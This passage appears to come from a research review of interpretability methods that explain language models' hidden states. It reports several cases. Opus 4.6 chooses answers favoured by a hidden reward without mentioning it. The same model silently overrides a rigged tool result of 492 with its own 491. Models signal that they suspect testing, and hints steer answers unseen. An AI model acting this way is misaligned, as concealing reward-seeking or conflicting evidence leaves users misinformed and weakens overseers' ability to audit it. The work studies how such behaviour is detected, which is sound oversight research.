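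In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the hidden state, which produced more odd answers than a random change did. This edit did not name the new answer, so it tests the description better than the rhyme edit did. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain answers.

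They make a similar point about descriptions in which a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, such descriptions appeared on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate generally fell when the researchers made tests more realistic. But a state that merely tracked how artificial the prompt looked would show the same pattern.

### Asking questions about a hidden state

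A researcher can train a model to answer questions about a hidden state, rather than hope that a description of the state mentions the relevant information. LatentQA and Activation Oracles both do this, using examples whose correct answers are known from the text or instructions. SelfIE and Patchscopes use an existing model without extra training.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on texts of up to 64 tokens. Each method received only the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token. The paper also tested its own method, AVPO, which reconstructs the text and then gives the reconstruction to a separate model that answers the question.

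| Method | Score on the main idea | Score on details |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| SelfIE | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| LatentQA | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| AVPO | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With AVPO, a reader can see where an error arose. For example, if the reconstruction names the wrong host of an awards ceremony, the error arose before the question-answering step. AVPO's lead in the table is probably inflated, because the model that scored the answers also supplied the rewards in AVPO's training. More than a quarter of its reconstructions were also highly repetitive. In a separate test with a different judge, though, AVPO invented patients' names in clinical summaries far less often than the trained question-answering methods did.

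A question can lead a model to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed the scores of their own question-answering models by up to 10%. When they asked why an assistant had answered a request about electronic locks in a certain way, one model made up a reason about memorable brand names. An NLA is given no question that could suggest a subject, so the subjects it brings up are more informative.

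### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of interpretability experiments. The models learned to answer three types of question:

- Which inputs make this feature active?
- If we replace this hidden state, does the output change, and to what?
- If we remove this part of the prompt, does the answer change, and to what?

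The second and third come closest to explaining an output because they concern what would have changed it. Researchers can also check any doubtful answer by running an experiment whose result it predicts.

Li and colleagues report that models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them on all three. They tested the first most fully, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model being explained. The table shows how well each explainer's descriptions of new features matched reference labels, and how well its descriptions of whole hidden states predicted where similar states would occur.

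| Explainer | Match with labels (0 to 1) | Correlation for whole states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned states | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| SelfIE | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The comparison with the most similar training feature shows that the trained models had learned more than a list of labels. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, did as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from storing information in a similar format rather than from self-knowledge in any stronger sense. The reference labels are also imperfect. Their own correlation with the features' activity was only 0.43, so a match of 0.76 does not mean that 76% of the explanations are true.

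### An answer of 491 when the tool returned 492

A case from Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.6 shows how a partial explanation can be true or misleading. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later returned to that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than features for the tool's 492 did. The explanation that the model answered 491 and not 492 because it relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool is therefore well supported. It is still partial, because it leaves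 out how the model calculated 491, why that result had more influence than the tool's, and why the model did not mention the tool.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not planned a deception. The explanation "The model planned to deceive the user about the tool" would sound more complete because it supplies a motive, but the earlier descriptions don't support it. Descriptions can miss things, so they don't rule out a plan either.

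The graph only estimates influence, so replacing the early 491 with 481 would test the partial explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the model should then output 481.

### What a description leaves out

Omission alone can make an explanation misleading. Denamganaï asked Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If the model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the answer. A linear probe could partly distinguish these cases from ones where the hint made no difference (AUROC 0.73 on general knowledge questions). Yet none of the 465 NLA descriptions at the same token mentioned a hint. They described the question's topic, so a reader might conclude that the model had answered from its knowledge of the subject. With Gemma 3 12B, the probe was more accurate, and again none of the 630 descriptions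 mentioned the hint. Descriptions of other tokens, which the experiment did not cover, might have mentioned it.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and the descriptions became no better at revealing a hint's influence after the first 100 training steps. Adding hidden states from other layers and earlier tokens didn't help either. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. But the probe results suggest that hidden states do contain some of this information, at least in other models, and that the verbaliser leaves it out because it contributes little to reconstruction.

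FVE measures only variance, at one layer and one token, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that a description covers 70% of the computation. In the test with the concealed motive, descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned the scoring system's biases as such, while those from an NLA just before the middle did. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version of the NLA that would describe the change between two layers instead of a single state.

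Matching the model's outputs doesn't make an explanation complete either. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) used the logit lens to treat each hidden state as an argument for "true" or "false", then combined the arguments by a fixed rule. The combined result agreed with up to 97% of the decisions of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. That makes the rule behaviourally faithful, but it doesn't show that the model combines its hidden states this way.

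### When part of an explanation is enough

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the reply long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples.

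The descriptions did not explain how the model chose each Russian word, and some of their details were probably invented. That hardly mattered, because the researchers needed only a lead they could check in the training data, and a false lead would have wasted some of their time.

Partial explanations are much less useful for showing that a model has no dangerous motive, because the motive may be in the part they leave out. If an auditor finds a known hidden motive in only 12–15% of attempts, a single clean report is weak evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of this kind of research.
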